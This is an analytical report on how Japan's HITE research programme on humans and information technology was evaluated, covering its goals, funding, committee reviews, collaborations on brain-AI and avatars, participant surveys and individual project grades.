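# Evaluations and final outcomes of HITE, Japan's research programme on humans and information technology

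## What HITE was and how JST evaluated it

The Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) was a Japanese research programme on how information technology, above all artificial intelligence, affects people and institutions. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, paid for it, and one of JST's centres, the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), ran it. The programme began in April 2016 and, according to RISTEX's *About HITE R&D Focus Area*, ended on 31 March 2024. Jiro Kokuryo, a professor at Keio University, led it as its supervisor. Around ten advisers, most of them academics, helped him choose projects, guide them and connect them with one another.

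A standing committee of outside experts reviewed HITE in early 2019, less than three years after it began, and again in 2024 as it closed. How much we can conclude from those reviews depends on what HITE had promised and how the committee worked.

### Aims

RISTEX began planning in January 2015, during a boom in deep learning. Its staff interviewed 72 experts and asked them to mark on a chart how strongly AI would change society and whether the prospect looked good or bad. Most expected a large change, but they disagreed about whether to welcome it, according to the programme's mid-term activity report, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価用資料* (Kokuryo, 2018). The planners concluded that expert assessment would not be enough and that people of many kinds should have a say, early in a technology's development, in what might count as a problem.

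This made HITE a programme for the "socialisation of technology", which RISTEX distinguishes from its more common problem-solving programmes. Problem-solving programmes address existing problems, so researchers can identify and recruit the people affected. In a programme like HITE, researchers start with a technology and look for problems it may cause as it spreads. The people who will be affected may not yet know that these problems concern them.

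In the first call, many applicants proposed using information technology to solve a social problem, but HITE wanted them to identify problems that the technology itself might cause. Even some advisers were unsure of this distinction at first. For the second call, in 2017, Kokuryo's team narrowed the subject to machines that learn and decide without their makers' direct involvement, and to the resulting need to rethink the human role.

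The education and science ministry set HITE's formal goals in April 2016. Researchers were to foresee good and bad changes, put them on the public agenda and devise responses. They were also to examine values, ethics and existing institutions, and offer a range of options. HITE's promised output was a "co-evolution platform", a lasting arrangement through which technology developers and society shape each other's choices. Developers would hear about likely social effects while they could still change a design, and the public, officials and company managers would learn what the technology can do and how to use it safely.

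Kokuryo's team named three components of the platform (shared concepts, a community and tools) but initially left its form open. One early idea was to build work on ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI) into JST's own technology research schemes. In 2018, Kokuryo stated the goal as either building a prototype of the platform or recommending that somebody build one. The final activity report, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料* (Kokuryo, 2023), omits the word "prototype" from the goal but keeps the option of a recommendation, so on a literal reading HITE could have met its goal without building anything.

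The platform was meant to serve a society in which people and information technology had reached *najimi*, a comfortable fit that grows through use. The Japanese word has no settled English equivalent. RISTEX's English summary uses "a harmonious relationship", Kokuryo's English statement of the goals describes the two sides as going "hand-in-hand", and the 2019 call for projects uses "a familiar relationship".

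The team declined to define najimi at the outset. Applicants had to write their own account of it in their proposals, and project leaders gave another when they finished. Kokuryo argued that norms change along with technology. For instance, how much disclosure of personal data people accept varies with the service, their generation and their values, so a fixed picture of the good society would decide in advance what counts as an invasion of privacy. The team's own view also changed. Its keywords for najimi in the first call included "human control" and "human-centred", but several projects then pointed out that a learning system keeps developing after its developers release it, and that people cannot fully control it. The team settled on a definition only in December 2023. That is a defensible way to run exploratory research, but it meant that the reviewers in 2019 had to judge progress towards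 a state the team had not yet defined.

### Calls, projects and money

HITE held four calls for projects. In the first two, it also offered small grants for preparatory studies lasting about half a year, and five of the ten studies led to full projects.

| Call | Project applications | Projects chosen | Preparatory studies chosen | Direct costs of projects (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 | 5 | 6 | 152.2 |
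| 2017 | 55 | 6 | 4 | 209.5 |
| 2018 | 50 | 7 | none | 255.1 |
| 2019, with the United Kingdom | 31 | 6 | none | 144.6 |
| Total | 190 | 24 | 10 | 761.5 |

About one in eight project applications succeeded. Kokuryo gives total direct costs of 787.498 million yen, of which 25.978 million went to preparatory studies and 761.52 million to the 24 projects, or about 32 million yen per project. Most projects ran for around three and a half years, so a typical team had about nine million yen a year. The smallest grant, 15.9 million yen, went to a project on the philosophy of AI, and the largest, 67 million, to one on how new technology affects the labour market. Because the published total is the sum of the projects and the studies, it leaves out whatever RISTEX spent on the programme's own booklets, retreats and symposia, and the full cost of HITE was higher.

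The fourth call was not part of the original plan. In September 2018 JST held a workshop with the Economic and Social Research Council, a British research funder, and the two agreed on a joint call for the following year with Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council. Reviewers in Japan interviewed 29 of the 31 applicants. Four assessors and a chair from each country then chose six projects at a board meeting in London. RISTEX lengthened the programme from six years to eight to accommodate them.

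The extension also accounts for most of the growth in the budget. In December 2018 Kokuryo expected to spend 622.5 million yen. Of the additional 165 million yen, 144.6 million went to the six joint projects and the rest to increases for four of the 2018 projects. The joint projects started in January 2020, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, and most took about a year longer than planned. There was no later call for proposals, so Kokuryo's team chose all 24 projects before the generative AI of 2022 and later appeared.

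### Why RISTEX reviews whole programmes

Hayashi (2024) explained in the lecture *政策評価の体制に関して* that Japan's national guidelines on evaluating research define a programme as a set of activities that serve the purpose of a policy. Under that definition, a programme can miss its purpose even if every project in it does good work, and a reader could not tell this from the project evaluations alone.

The government added programme evaluation to the guidelines in 2012, but for years ministries did little of it. The Institute for Future Engineering's *プログラムの運営・評価のための調査・分析方法の設計及び試行* (2019) gives three causes: ministries had not organised their policies as programmes, they gave priority to other compulsory reviews, and their staff did not know how to do the work and found it a burden. RISTEX was an exception. According to *実質的なプログラム化に向けたRISTEX評価の取り組み* (2016), an account by Ando, a JST official, RISTEX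 had been reviewing its programmes for more than ten years by the time HITE started.

For programmes set up between 2007 and 2010, RISTEX appointed a separate outside panel each time, which also evaluated the individual projects. Ando wrote that panel members needed a long time to understand what they were judging and that nobody could compare one programme with another. In 2015 RISTEX replaced the panels with a single steering evaluation committee for all its programmes and left the evaluation of projects to the programmes themselves. It also wanted a simpler outside review based on a good self-evaluation. According to Ando, the main purpose was for RISTEX to learn how to run its next programmes better, and measuring what a programme had changed in society was less important.

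### The review, step by step

For each review, the programme's managers first wrote an activity report assessing their own work under headings set by the committee. The committee members read the report, heard a presentation by Kokuryo, questioned him and discussed the programme among themselves. At a second meeting they went through a draft of their findings. The managers then checked the draft for factual errors, and the committee issued the final text, which JST publishes with the reviewers' names and the criteria.

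| Step | Mid-term review | Final review |
|---|---|---|
| Managers submit the activity report | 10 December 2018 | 15 December 2023 |
| Members read it | 11 to 26 December 2018 | 19 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| Presentation, questions and discussion | 10 January 2019 | 18 January 2024 |
| Committee discusses the draft | 4 March 2019 | 29 February 2024 |
| Managers check the facts | 13 to 25 March 2019 | mid to late March 2024 |
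| Date of the final report | 29 March 2019 | 15 April 2024 |

The criteria had three main parts: what RISTEX calls the "story" (the problem and the route to a solution), process and outcomes. RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価のための調査分析* (2018), a survey of advisers and project members commissioned for the mid-term review, lists the detailed questions. For the story, the committee asked whether the managers had analysed the problem concretely and set a specific goal that they could reach by the end of the programme or within two or three years of it. For process, it considered the mix of projects, the handling of difficulties and the effort to involve people outside the programme. For outcomes, it considered results so far, expected results and whether the managers' own analysis of those results was sound. The final review added unexpected outcomes, the programme's fit with RISTEX's policies,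 and what HITE had achieved that other funding schemes could not have.

Ando acknowledged a weakness in judging programmes this way. RISTEX's programmes tend to start with a vague story, and she reported the view that a supervisor shows skill by making it concrete along the way. But managers then tend to work out the logic of their project mix after the event, which obscures the link between the original goal and the chosen projects. This happened in HITE, where Kokuryo's team introduced its five categories of project in 2017 and then sorted the five projects of 2016 into them as well. This qualifies the committee's later finding that HITE had covered its planned range of projects.

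The committee had eight members each time. Tatsujiro Suzuki, who directed a research centre on the abolition of nuclear weapons at Nagasaki University, chaired it in 2019. Takayuki Hayashi of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, the lecturer on the national guidelines, chaired it in 2024. Hayashi had been an ordinary member in 2019, and three others also served both times: Yoko Kamio, who by 2024 headed a clinic, Tatsuhiro Kamisato of Chiba University, and Yasuhide Nakamura, by then president of the Friends of WHO Japan. JST's rules encourage such continuity when one review builds on another. The four new members in 2024 were a journalist, an environmental researcher, an executive director of the research institute RIKEN and a university vice-president. None of the eight was listed as holding a post in a computing department, so the committee was better placed to judge HITE's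 management and social purpose than the technical side of its projects.

Committee members could not have conflicts of interest. The rules, reprinted in RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 中間評価報告書* (2019), exclude relatives of the people under review, colleagues in the same department or company, close collaborators, former teachers or students with close ties, and direct competitors. The committee declared in both reports that it had no such members. But in both 2019 and 2024 it was partly judging a design that it had helped to shape. RISTEX has the committee meet a programme's managers in the first year, and it met HITE's on 20 December 2016. Kokuryo's team drew on the members' comments when it defined the components of the platform and chose the themes to stress in the next call. RISTEX, which ran HITE, also helped to settle the detailed evaluation criteria.

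Under JST's rules, reviewers should put quality ahead of numbers, single out what is good and draw lessons from failures. Neither review ends in a score. The source of the committee's information matters more for judging HITE's results. The 2019 report and RISTEX's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価報告書* (2024) say that the members read the activity report, heard the supervisor, asked questions and debated. They mention no project visits, no interviews by the committee with the companies, officials or citizens HITE was meant to influence, and no independent measurement of effects. RISTEX requires managers to consult participants and other interested parties before writing their report. HITE's managers did this through surveys, but the committee received the answers as part of the managers' case for the programme.

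RISTEX's staff knew this self-evaluation had limits. Early in 2017 they tried a fuller version on another programme, about cooperation between generations. Ando and Tahara (2017), in *RISTEXにおける共創的研究開発プログラムの評価*, reported that there was time only for questionnaires and that the programme's managers had too little time to discuss the answers. The committee found the material useful but worried about the work involved.

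Timing also limited the final review. When Kokuryo's team submitted its activity report in December 2023, five of the six joint projects with Britain had yet to report and be evaluated, which was due to happen in January 2024. The committee heard Kokuryo that January and dated its report two weeks after HITE closed, too early to assess effects that take years to appear. RISTEX used to carry out follow-up evaluations for this purpose. *「科学技術と人間」研究開発領域 研究開発プログラム「21世紀の科学技術リテラシー」 追跡評価報告書* (2013), for example, evaluates projects that RISTEX had chosen in 2005. These evaluations were expensive and needed their own committees, and from 2015 RISTEX replaced them with follow-up surveys.

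## What the programme and its participants reported

The final activity report was the committee's main evidence in 2024. In it, Kokuryo gave the most space to collaborations with two other JST programmes, one on brain science and one on avatars. In these collaborations, HITE tried its methods on technology others were building. Kokuryo also described joint work among HITE's own projects, researchers' activities outside academia and a survey of the projects.

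Kokuryo's team reported many outputs, such as guidelines, surveys and exhibitions, and a few figures on reach, such as visitor numbers. It reported very few effects, meaning changes to experiments, rules or laws, although HITE wanted its co-evolution platform to produce them. When asked about unexpected outcomes, the team answered that there were none in particular, which is odd for an exploratory programme.

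### The brain-AI collaboration

Yuji Ikegaya, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, leads a project that JST has funded since 2018 through ERATO, one of its basic research schemes. His team implants chips in rats' brains to supply information the animals cannot normally sense. It also uses AI to decode brain activity and feed the result back. The team hopes to link brains to the internet and to one another. JST's *ELSI initiative in BRAIN-AI Hybrid Technology* lists problems this raises, including the privacy of information inside the brain, inequality between people with and without enhanced abilities, and responsibility for decisions made through a brain-computer interface.

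During the selection of ERATO projects, reviewers warned that this one needed thorough ELSI work and support from JST. In July 2019 the JST department in charge asked RISTEX for advice. HITE was then the only RISTEX programme dealing with ELSI.

HITE's managers and advisers worried that outsiders might think ethics was now HITE's responsibility and no longer Ikegaya's, or might see the collaboration as a shield to protect the researchers from public criticism. Kokuryo's team therefore wrote guidelines, which both sides accepted before they began. Ikegaya's researchers would learn to examine the social implications of their own work, each side would stay independent, and they would share the costs equally. In a first phase, the two sides would get to know each other's work and then decide whether to continue. But the guidelines also listed "raising social acceptance" as a purpose of the work.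 This gave some grounds for the worry about a shield, because people who want the public to accept a technology have a reason to play down objections to it.

The pandemic delayed the start until December 2020. In four meetings up to April 2021, Ikegaya's team explained its research, HITE's researchers explained the history of ELSI, and the two groups discussed the unease between scientists and society. The second phase ran from July 2021 to March 2023 and included nine regular meetings, seven study sessions on the neuroscience and two online workshops with members of the public.

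It also included a survey of 2,000 citizens and 108 neuroscience researchers by Ryuma Shineha, who led a HITE project of his own, and Shu Ishida, both of Osaka University. According to a press release (JST, 2022), the citizens knew little about neuroscience, but a high percentage wanted the research to go ahead. Asked what would make the use of brain information acceptable, citizens cared more than researchers about possible risks, the seriousness of accidents and the response to them. Researchers cared more about scientific validity and benefits. They were also more interested in stigma, fair access and well-being, while citizens may have been more interested in privacy and the use of brain data in criminal investigations. The press release gives no percentages, so it is unclear from it how large these differences were.

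The partners then published a joint statement on the project's approach to ELSI, the problems that brain-AI technology creates, the arguments against the technology and the proper role of ELSI work. They put it on ERATO's website because they regarded the whole exercise as Ikegaya's own ELSI activity. Osaka University issued five papers on related subjects, such as manipulation and legal rights over one's own brain data.

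Sources outside HITE confirm that much of this took place, although nearly all of them come from JST. The statement's reading list, JST's *脳AI融合テクノロジーのELSIに関する議論*, credits a HITE philosophy team with preparing material, and the collaboration's booklet, JST's *脳とAIが融合する未来を、科学と人文知から考察する越境型プロジェクト*, names both programmes on its cover. JST's *ERATO 池谷脳AI融合プロジェクト中間評価概要書*, a mid-term evaluation of Ikegaya's project, comes closest to an outside judgement. Its nine reviewers praised the project's careful, organised approach to bioethics and thought it could become a model for neuroscience. They did not mention HITE, so it is unclear how much of the praise HITE deserves.

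Kokuryo's team names no experiment that Ikegaya's group changed or dropped because of the collaboration. According to the final activity report, the ERATO side valued seeing its work from a new angle and believed that the ELSI activity had secured a degree of public trust. Nobody reported measuring trust before and after, so this is the researchers' impression. Gaining public trust is also close to the benefit that had worried HITE's advisers at the outset.

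### Avatars and "inclusive productivity"

Moonshot is a Japanese government scheme for ambitious research. Its Goal 1 is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050, mainly through "cybernetic avatars", which are robots or on-screen figures that a person operates remotely. HITE worked with Norihiro Hagita, who directs Goal 1, and with the three avatar projects led by Hiroshi Ishiguro, Ryota Kanai and Kouta Minamizawa.

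In the collaboration, HITE's team mapped the problems of an ageing society and wrote scenarios for 2040, but then had trouble finding a subject. Hagita remarked that he wanted to think about what wealth is, and this led the team to productivity. The government expected avatars to raise productivity as the workforce shrank, while the engineers hoped that avatars would bring disabled and older people into social life. The team thought these two aims conflicted under the usual measure of productivity.

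Kokuryo's team planned about a year of sessions. The four it held took two years:

| Date | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Online panel | Agreement that output per worker discourages the inclusion of less productive people |
| November 2021 | Online seminar on measuring well-being | No agreement on how to put a number on it |
| October to December 2022 | Visits to the three avatar projects | Better understanding of the technology |
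| August 2023 | Workshop, mostly in person | Debate on a new measure, often heated |

After the second session, the team gave up trying to combine money and well-being in one figure. It proposed to treat them separately and to change only the economic measure. Labour productivity is total output divided by the labour that produced it, while "inclusive productivity" divides total output by the whole population, including people who do not work.

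Suppose 50 people in a population of 100 work and together produce 500 units. Ten more then start work, perhaps through avatars, and produce 4 units each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 60 |
| Total output | 500 | 540 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 9 |
| Output per head of population | 5 | 5.4 |

Output per worker, the usual measure, has fallen from 10 to 9, although the country has more goods and more people in work. Output per head, the new measure, has risen from 5 to 5.4. It equals output per worker multiplied by the share of the population that works, which was 10 × 0.5 before and is 9 × 0.6 now. Avatars can raise it either by making each worker more productive or by enabling more people to work. Any new worker who produces something raises output per head, but only one who produces more than the current average of 10 raises output per worker.

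The arithmetic is sound, but the idea is less new than its name suggests, because a country's gross domestic product divided by its population is GDP per head, a familiar figure in economics. It leaves out everything about well-being that the second session had failed to measure. It counts a badly paid job that makes someone miserable as a gain, but gives no credit for an avatar that lets a housebound person meet friends. Employers can also still raise their output per worker by hiring only the most productive applicants.

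Kokuryo's team said that when two goals conflict and nobody can change their wording, redefining the indicator may look like a trick but sometimes works. The team called the result a first step for Goal 1 in communicating with the Cabinet Office and the public. It did not report that the Cabinet Office or Hagita had adopted the measure, and its own report is the only source for the sessions. The collaboration was a weak test of the methods HITE's projects had developed, because the team consisted entirely of HITE's managers and advisers, although members of two HITE projects joined the discussion at the second session.

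### Molecular robots, responsibility and the END exhibition

HITE's managers also connected its projects with one another. Akihiko Konagaya, an engineer, worked on molecular robots, tiny devices built from molecules. He feared that they might be turned into weapons or be unsafe in the human body. At a conference in the United States he had seen ELSI researchers working alongside engineers, but he could not find such partners in Japan. Shineha's group studied the social side of new technology but had few contacts among information technology researchers. Both applied to HITE in 2016. According to the mid-term activity report, the managers arranged for them to meet while each was doing a preparatory study. Shineha then chose molecular robots as a case for his method of technology assessment, and HITE funded both projects the following year.

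The main output was a set of guidelines for researchers in the field to govern their own work. Of everything in Kokuryo's report, this comes closest to the original idea of engineers and ELSI researchers shaping a technology early. He does not say how many laboratories follow the guidelines. An October 2022 entry in JST's list of HITE news is about a press release by JAMSTEC, Japan's marine research agency, on related work by the two projects, but does not mention the guidelines.

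Three projects from the 2017 call studied who is responsible when an AI system causes an accident. Takako Yoshida approached this through psychology and brain science, Minoru Asada's team through law and Kazuya Matsuura through philosophy. HITE's managers invited them to a joint discussion for a programme booklet. The researchers concluded that criminal law assumes a person who freely controls an object, and that this assumption fits poorly with a machine that learns. They later held joint seminars and events.

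Kokuryo's team saw a chance to influence policy here. In June 2018 it discussed a new approach to criminal law with Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor in Asada's project, and decided to concentrate on automated driving. On 19 November it held an afternoon session with a Nagoya University group. The speakers included a lawyer, a director of an automated-driving developer and the head of an institute that works on safety standards for automated vehicles. About 80 people attended, including JST's president and an unstated number of JST staff. In its report a month later, the team said that it had learned where national policy stood and had got a sense of whether its proposals were reasonable, but it did not report any change in the rules.

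HITE reached its largest reported audience through END, an exhibition about death. Masahiko Shoji's project, which used manga and other media to discuss technology, first held it in November 2021. Visitors considered what should happen to their personal data after they die, and whether AI should produce "new" works by dead artists. The railway and property group Tokyu organised a revised version in May and June 2022, with help from Shoji's group, and it drew nearly 10,000 visitors. Kokuryo gives no attendance figure for the original. Tokyu's decision to repeat the exhibition is a good sign that it appealed to people outside research. The report does not cover what visitors learned or thought.

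### Seats on government bodies

Kokuryo's team also listed the government committees on which HITE researchers served. Serving on a committee can help research influence policy, but the dates in the final activity report make it hard to attribute the researchers' appointments to HITE.

| Researcher | Body | Seat from | HITE funding from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisa Ema | Communications ministry, AI Network Society council | October 2016 | November 2016 |
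| Fumio Shimpo | Same council | October 2016 | November 2016 |
| Isamu Yamamoto | Same council | October 2016 | October 2017 |
| Hiroshi Nakagawa | Same council, panel on AI governance | November 2018 | January 2020 |
| Hiroshi Nakagawa | Fair Trade Commission, study group on digital markets | July 2020 | January 2020 |
| Arisa Ema | Cabinet Office, AI Strategy Council | May 2023 | November 2016 |

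The first four appointments came before the researcher had received any HITE funding, so in those cases HITE chose people the government was already consulting. HITE may have contributed to the two later appointments, but Ema joined the AI Strategy Council more than three years after her HITE project ended, and she had sat on the communications ministry's council throughout. HITE may still have given members better material to take into meetings, but showing that would require tracing a particular idea from a project into a committee's text.

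Inatani is the best case for such a search. The team reported that government had adopted and developed his proposals on law and governance. He sat on an economy ministry panel on governance and presented a redesign of legal liability to it in August 2020, nearly three years after Asada's project began. In August 2022 the ministry published a report on "agile governance", an approach in which the authorities and companies keep revising rules as technology changes. This timing is consistent with HITE having influenced the report. But the team did not identify which parts of the report came from Inatani, or which of his ideas came from his HITE work, and it quoted no official on the matter.

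Outside government, Yuichi Washida ran workshops for companies including Panasonic and Hitachi on his method of imagining future changes. He told Kokuryo's team in 2018 that his HITE project had brought him many more requests. This account is second-hand, but it connects the project to an increase in demand, unlike the list of committee seats.

### The 2018 survey

The Institute for Future Engineering ran the survey for the mid-term review over about two weeks in May and June 2018. All 11 advisers and 49 of 57 project members answered its online questionnaires. The 49 included all 27 project and group leaders and 22 of the 30 other members. HITE's staff had selected the 57, mainly from project leaders, people who had come to the programme's retreats and people on its mailing list, so the sample leaned towards the more involved members.

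Of the 49 respondents, 11 said that the programme's activities had influenced how they carried out their project, 27 said that they had to some extent, nine reported little influence and two reported none. Even if none of the eight people who did not reply had felt any influence, the first two groups would still make up 38 of 57, or two thirds. So HITE's managers did affect the work of the people they had listed. The question did not cover whether the influence was good, though many of the written comments were favourable. Members most often named the retreats as the activity that had mattered.

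All 11 advisers expected HITE to achieve its goals at least to some degree, but they were helping to run it, so their criticisms are more informative. Three thought HITE had too little of a network with the people who would use or spread its results, three felt they had too little contact with the projects, and two thought HITE had not responded well enough to changes in the world around it. Among project members, only nine said they were doing enough to reach their intended users. Another 29 said they were doing something, ten planned to, and one had no plans to. The institute asked who those users were and found most answers vague, such as "citizens" and "government".

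Written comments in the survey report partly explain this. Thirty members commented on the co-evolution platform, and their ideas of it varied widely, from a channel for delivering finished research to a way for researchers to talk to one another. One wrote that nobody had a clear picture of it. Some were content to pursue their own aims, and one researcher could not understand why RISTEX did not value academic research for its own sake. Others said that researchers lacked the time and experience to put results into practice.

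The harshest critic wrote that the managers did not know who each project's users were and had not worked out who would benefit from HITE as a whole. In this critic's view, that made HITE little different from an ordinary research grant. Another critic feared that RISTEX was so anxious to please scientists elsewhere in JST that it was neglecting society, and that it would end up unwanted by both.

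In the mid-term activity report, Kokuryo's team accepted part of the criticism, saying its work on combining results and passing them to users was somewhat inadequate. It suggested a working group or extra advisers. The team had not yet begun to work out how to get results into the government's next science and technology plan or the school curriculum, and the outcomes it reported in 2023 include neither.

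### The 2023 survey

HITE's managers surveyed the projects again between 13 October and 7 November 2023, just before they submitted their final report. This time they asked for answers by project, and 16 of the 24 replied. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Projects out of 16 | Possible range out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The research would not have happened without HITE | 11 | 11 to 19 |
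| HITE speeded up the research | 8 | 8 to 16 |
| The content would have been different | 8 | 8 to 16 |
| HITE strengthened the base of knowledge or people | 12 | 12 to 20 |
| HITE widened networks with researchers | 13 | 13 to 21 |
| HITE widened networks beyond researchers | 11 | 11 to 19 |

The right-hand column shows the range of possible results when the eight missing projects are included. If all eight would have gone ahead anyway, HITE made the difference for 11 of 24 projects, or 46 per cent. If none would have, the figure is 19 of 24, or 79 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the survey whether HITE was decisive for a majority. The missing replies may also not be random, since five of the projects had ended in March 2020 and their teams had less reason to reply.

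Eleven of the 16 projects said that their research would not have happened without HITE, and eight said that HITE had sped it up, so at least three must have said both. The two answers contradict each other if they refer to the same work. These projects may have meant that one part of their work depended on HITE and another part only benefited from it, but the overlap suggests that they did not answer the question about what would have happened without HITE very strictly.

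Grant recipients are poorly placed to judge whether their research would have gone ahead without HITE, because they don't know what other money they would have found. They were also replying to the programme that had funded them, for a report that would help to defend it. Their answers about networks are more believable, because people know whom they have met. To test whether the research depended on HITE, RISTEX could have asked rejected applicants whether they had gone ahead with other funding.

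## The evaluations of individual projects

HITE's managers also evaluated each project at or near the end of its grant. These evaluations give more information about a project's findings than the surveys do, because the evaluators compared its results with the goals its researchers had set. They are also more critical, but nearly all the evaluators had helped to run HITE.

### Who evaluated the projects

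RISTEX published the results as short reports, each titled *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* ("ex-post evaluation report on a research and development project"). For the six projects evaluated in 2022, RISTEX lists 13 evaluators: Kokuryo, his deputy Hideaki Shiroyama, nine advisers and two evaluation specialists from other universities. In 2024 the same people, except one of the specialists, evaluated seven more projects. The specialists had joined in February 2020, after HITE had chosen all 24 projects. The other 11 evaluators belonged to the team that chose and guided the projects.

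According to Kokuryo, each of the 18 projects from the first three calls had its own two or three advisers, and project members said that having an adviser at their meetings kept them alert. RISTEX does not say whether these advisers stepped aside when the evaluators discussed the projects they had advised.

Some evaluators had other ties to the researchers. Kaoru Sunada worked at the same institute as Masahiko Shoji, whose project she helped evaluate. Fumihiro Murakami worked at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank that did joint research with Hirotaka Osawa's project. Fumio Shimpo, who led a project on law, was a professor in Kokuryo's faculty at Keio University, but RISTEX's report on that project does not list its evaluators. The steering evaluation committee's conflict-of-interest rules cover ties of this kind, but RISTEX does not mention anyone withdrawing from the project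 evaluations.

The evaluators also chose and guided the projects, so a weak project reflects badly on them. This gives them a reason to think well of the projects, which makes their praise somewhat less reliable and their criticisms easier to believe.

The procedure was similar in both rounds. Researchers submitted a final report, the evaluators read it, and the researchers then gave a presentation and answered questions. The evaluators drafted their findings, and the project leaders could correct factual errors. The evaluators judged whether the goals were appropriate, how well the researchers had run the project, how far they had achieved their goals, whether others were likely to use the results, and what the project had contributed to HITE. RISTEX lists no outside referees or interviews with users of the results.

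When the steering evaluation committee reviewed the whole programme, it could have seen at most drafts of the 2024 project evaluations, which covered seven of the 24 projects. The hearings for these projects took place on 29 and 31 January, after the committee had heard Kokuryo. RISTEX issued the results, including those for Shoji's project, in May, after the committee had completed its final report.

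### The grades

Each evaluation begins with an overall grade in words. The three grades in the table below are 十分な成果が得られた ("sufficient results"), 一定の成果が得られた ("a certain level of results") and 成果は得られたが限定的 ("limited results"). The second is fainter praise than it may sound in English, closer to "some results". RISTEX does not define the grades or say whether there were others above or below them.

| Project leader | Subject | Date of report | Overall grade |
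|---|---|---|---|
| Arisa Ema | Awareness of differing values in debates on AI | July 2020 | A certain level |
| Hideyuki Ando | Information technology and well-being | July 2020 | A certain level |
| Fumio Shimpo | Law and institutions for AI and robots | Undated | Sufficient |
| Hirotaka Osawa | AI in science fiction | August 2022 | A certain level |
| Takayuki Suzuki | Philosophy of AI | August 2022 | Limited |
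| Isamu Yamamoto | New technology and the labour market | August 2022 | Sufficient |
| Masahiko Shoji | Dialogue and media | May 2024 | Sufficient |
| Tatsuhiko Inatani | Legal liability for accidents involving machines | May 2024 | Sufficient |
| Peter Mantello | AI that reads emotions | May 2024 | "Satisfactory" |

The table covers nine of the 24 projects. They are not a random sample, so the grades of the other 15 may be distributed differently. Mantello's grade comes from JST's English-language *Research and Development Project Post-Evaluation Report* (2024), and it is unclear which Japanese grade it corresponds to.

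The evaluators also graded each of the five criteria, and a project's overall grade could be higher than its grade for results. Ema's project was graded "limited" for results but "a certain level" overall. Inatani's was graded "a certain level" for results and "sufficient" overall. The evaluators did not explain how they weighed the criteria.

The evaluators were also sometimes inconsistent. They wrote that Suzuki's project had contributed to HITE "to some extent", then called its contribution very large at the end of the same passage. They did much the same with Yamamoto's project. Their reasons are therefore a better guide to the projects than small differences in grade.

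### Manga, science fiction and philosophy

Shoji's project aimed to create a platform for dialogue between technologists and society. It had five goals: to bring people from different fields together, to turn their discussions into media content, to reach policymakers and company managers, to analyse feedback, and to develop a method for spreading ideas through the media. HITE's managers also expected it to publicise the programme. They had chosen it partly because its members included Yuna Tsukada, the editor who already produced HITE's booklets and had coined the programme's Japanese name.

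The evaluators praised the project's use of manga and exhibitions, especially the END exhibition about death, which reached a larger audience than they had expected. They also credited the booklets with establishing HITE's brand. They considered the results excellent for the first two goals but found too few activities aimed at policymakers and business. They wanted more theory about outreach methods. They also wanted more thought about how people from different fields can talk to one another at all, and about the quality of the public's interest as well as its quantity. One visitor to END had asked for examples involving biology, robots or AI next time. The evaluators took this as a sign that the exhibition had focused on attitudes to death and left the connection with technology unclear.

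They were also unsure how much the project had contributed to a *lasting* platform, which was its main purpose and close to HITE's own. The "sufficient" grade seems to rest on the project's audience and its services to HITE. The managers had wanted publicity for their programme and could tell whether they had got it, but they were not neutral judges of its value.

Osawa's project started from the complaint that engineers used science fiction merely to advertise technology, so that neither they nor the public imagined anything new. His team analysed 115 descriptions of AI in science fiction, using statistical methods that group similar cases, and found four types:

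| Type | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Human | Resembles a person, like the robot boy Astro Boy, and does housework or physical labour |
| Machine | A tool with little self-awareness or language, which may run out of control because it is inflexible |
| Buddy | Does not look human but works with people, like a talking car |
| Infrastructure | Learns well, has many uses and manages or watches over surroundings; appeared after the spread of the internet |

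The types differ in how intelligent and how human the AI is. The team concluded that the human and machine types are based on stereotypes and are risky guides to real technology, while the other two might help people think about future societies. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* accepted the study.

The project also tested science fiction prototyping, in which people write stories about imaginary products to explore possible futures. New recruits at the Mitsubishi Research Institute used either this method or a conventional scenario method. Both produced ideas that were about equally acceptable to business. The science fiction groups' visions were more provocative, enjoyable and novel, but less realistic. Their members also talked to one another more, whereas the scenario groups tended to build on the best individual idea. The evaluators did not report how many people took part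 or who rated the visions, so it is hard to know how far to trust the comparison.

The evaluators thought the project had helped to start a boom in science fiction prototyping in Japan. But they rated it "a certain level", mainly because its results were hard to see. The pandemic had delayed a planned website, so the public could read the findings on AI in fiction only in academic papers. The final report described activities but hardly any results, and the evaluators had learned more from the presentation. They also wanted a deeper account of how people's imaginations had changed, which was the project's aim, and some discussion of ELSI.

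Suzuki's project tried to update the philosophy of AI. During the AI boom of the 1980s, philosophers had argued about what machines could and could not do. In the boom of the 2010s, there was much work on the ethics of AI but little on this older question. Suzuki's team reviewed the literature, interviewed engineers, and concluded that the earlier debates could be reduced to two problems.

The first problem is understanding meaning. Many philosophers had held that a machine cannot be generally intelligent unless its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. The team suggested that such connections might not be necessary, because deep learning systems may acquire concepts without explicit definitions. The second problem is relevance, or how a machine can tell which of countless facts matter to a task. The team thought that deep learning might partly solve this, because it can approximate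 very complex relations between parts and wholes. It considered neither problem solved, and argued that both lead back to the question of whether intelligence needs a body.

The team also saw no prospect of general-purpose intelligence of the biological kind and concluded that researchers would do better to develop AI for specific tasks. This conclusion looks wrong in hindsight, since ChatGPT appeared within months of the evaluation and general-purpose models now do a very wide range of work.

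The evaluators valued the team's careful review, its website of interviews and reading guides, and the interest it had revived among Japanese philosophers. The "limited" grade reflected missing outputs. The team did not produce the promised concept maps and classification charts, and it had almost no exchanges with technologists and the public, partly because of the pandemic. It had failed to hire a postdoctoral researcher as planned, and its philosophers spent much of their time learning about AI. The evaluators also found that the project had organised old problems well but identified no new ones.

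The evaluators acknowledged the difficulties. They noted that the philosophers had now learned the basics and could build on them, and that Suzuki had become a central member of HITE's brain-AI collaboration. Even so, they judged the project more strictly against its promised outputs than they had judged Shoji's.
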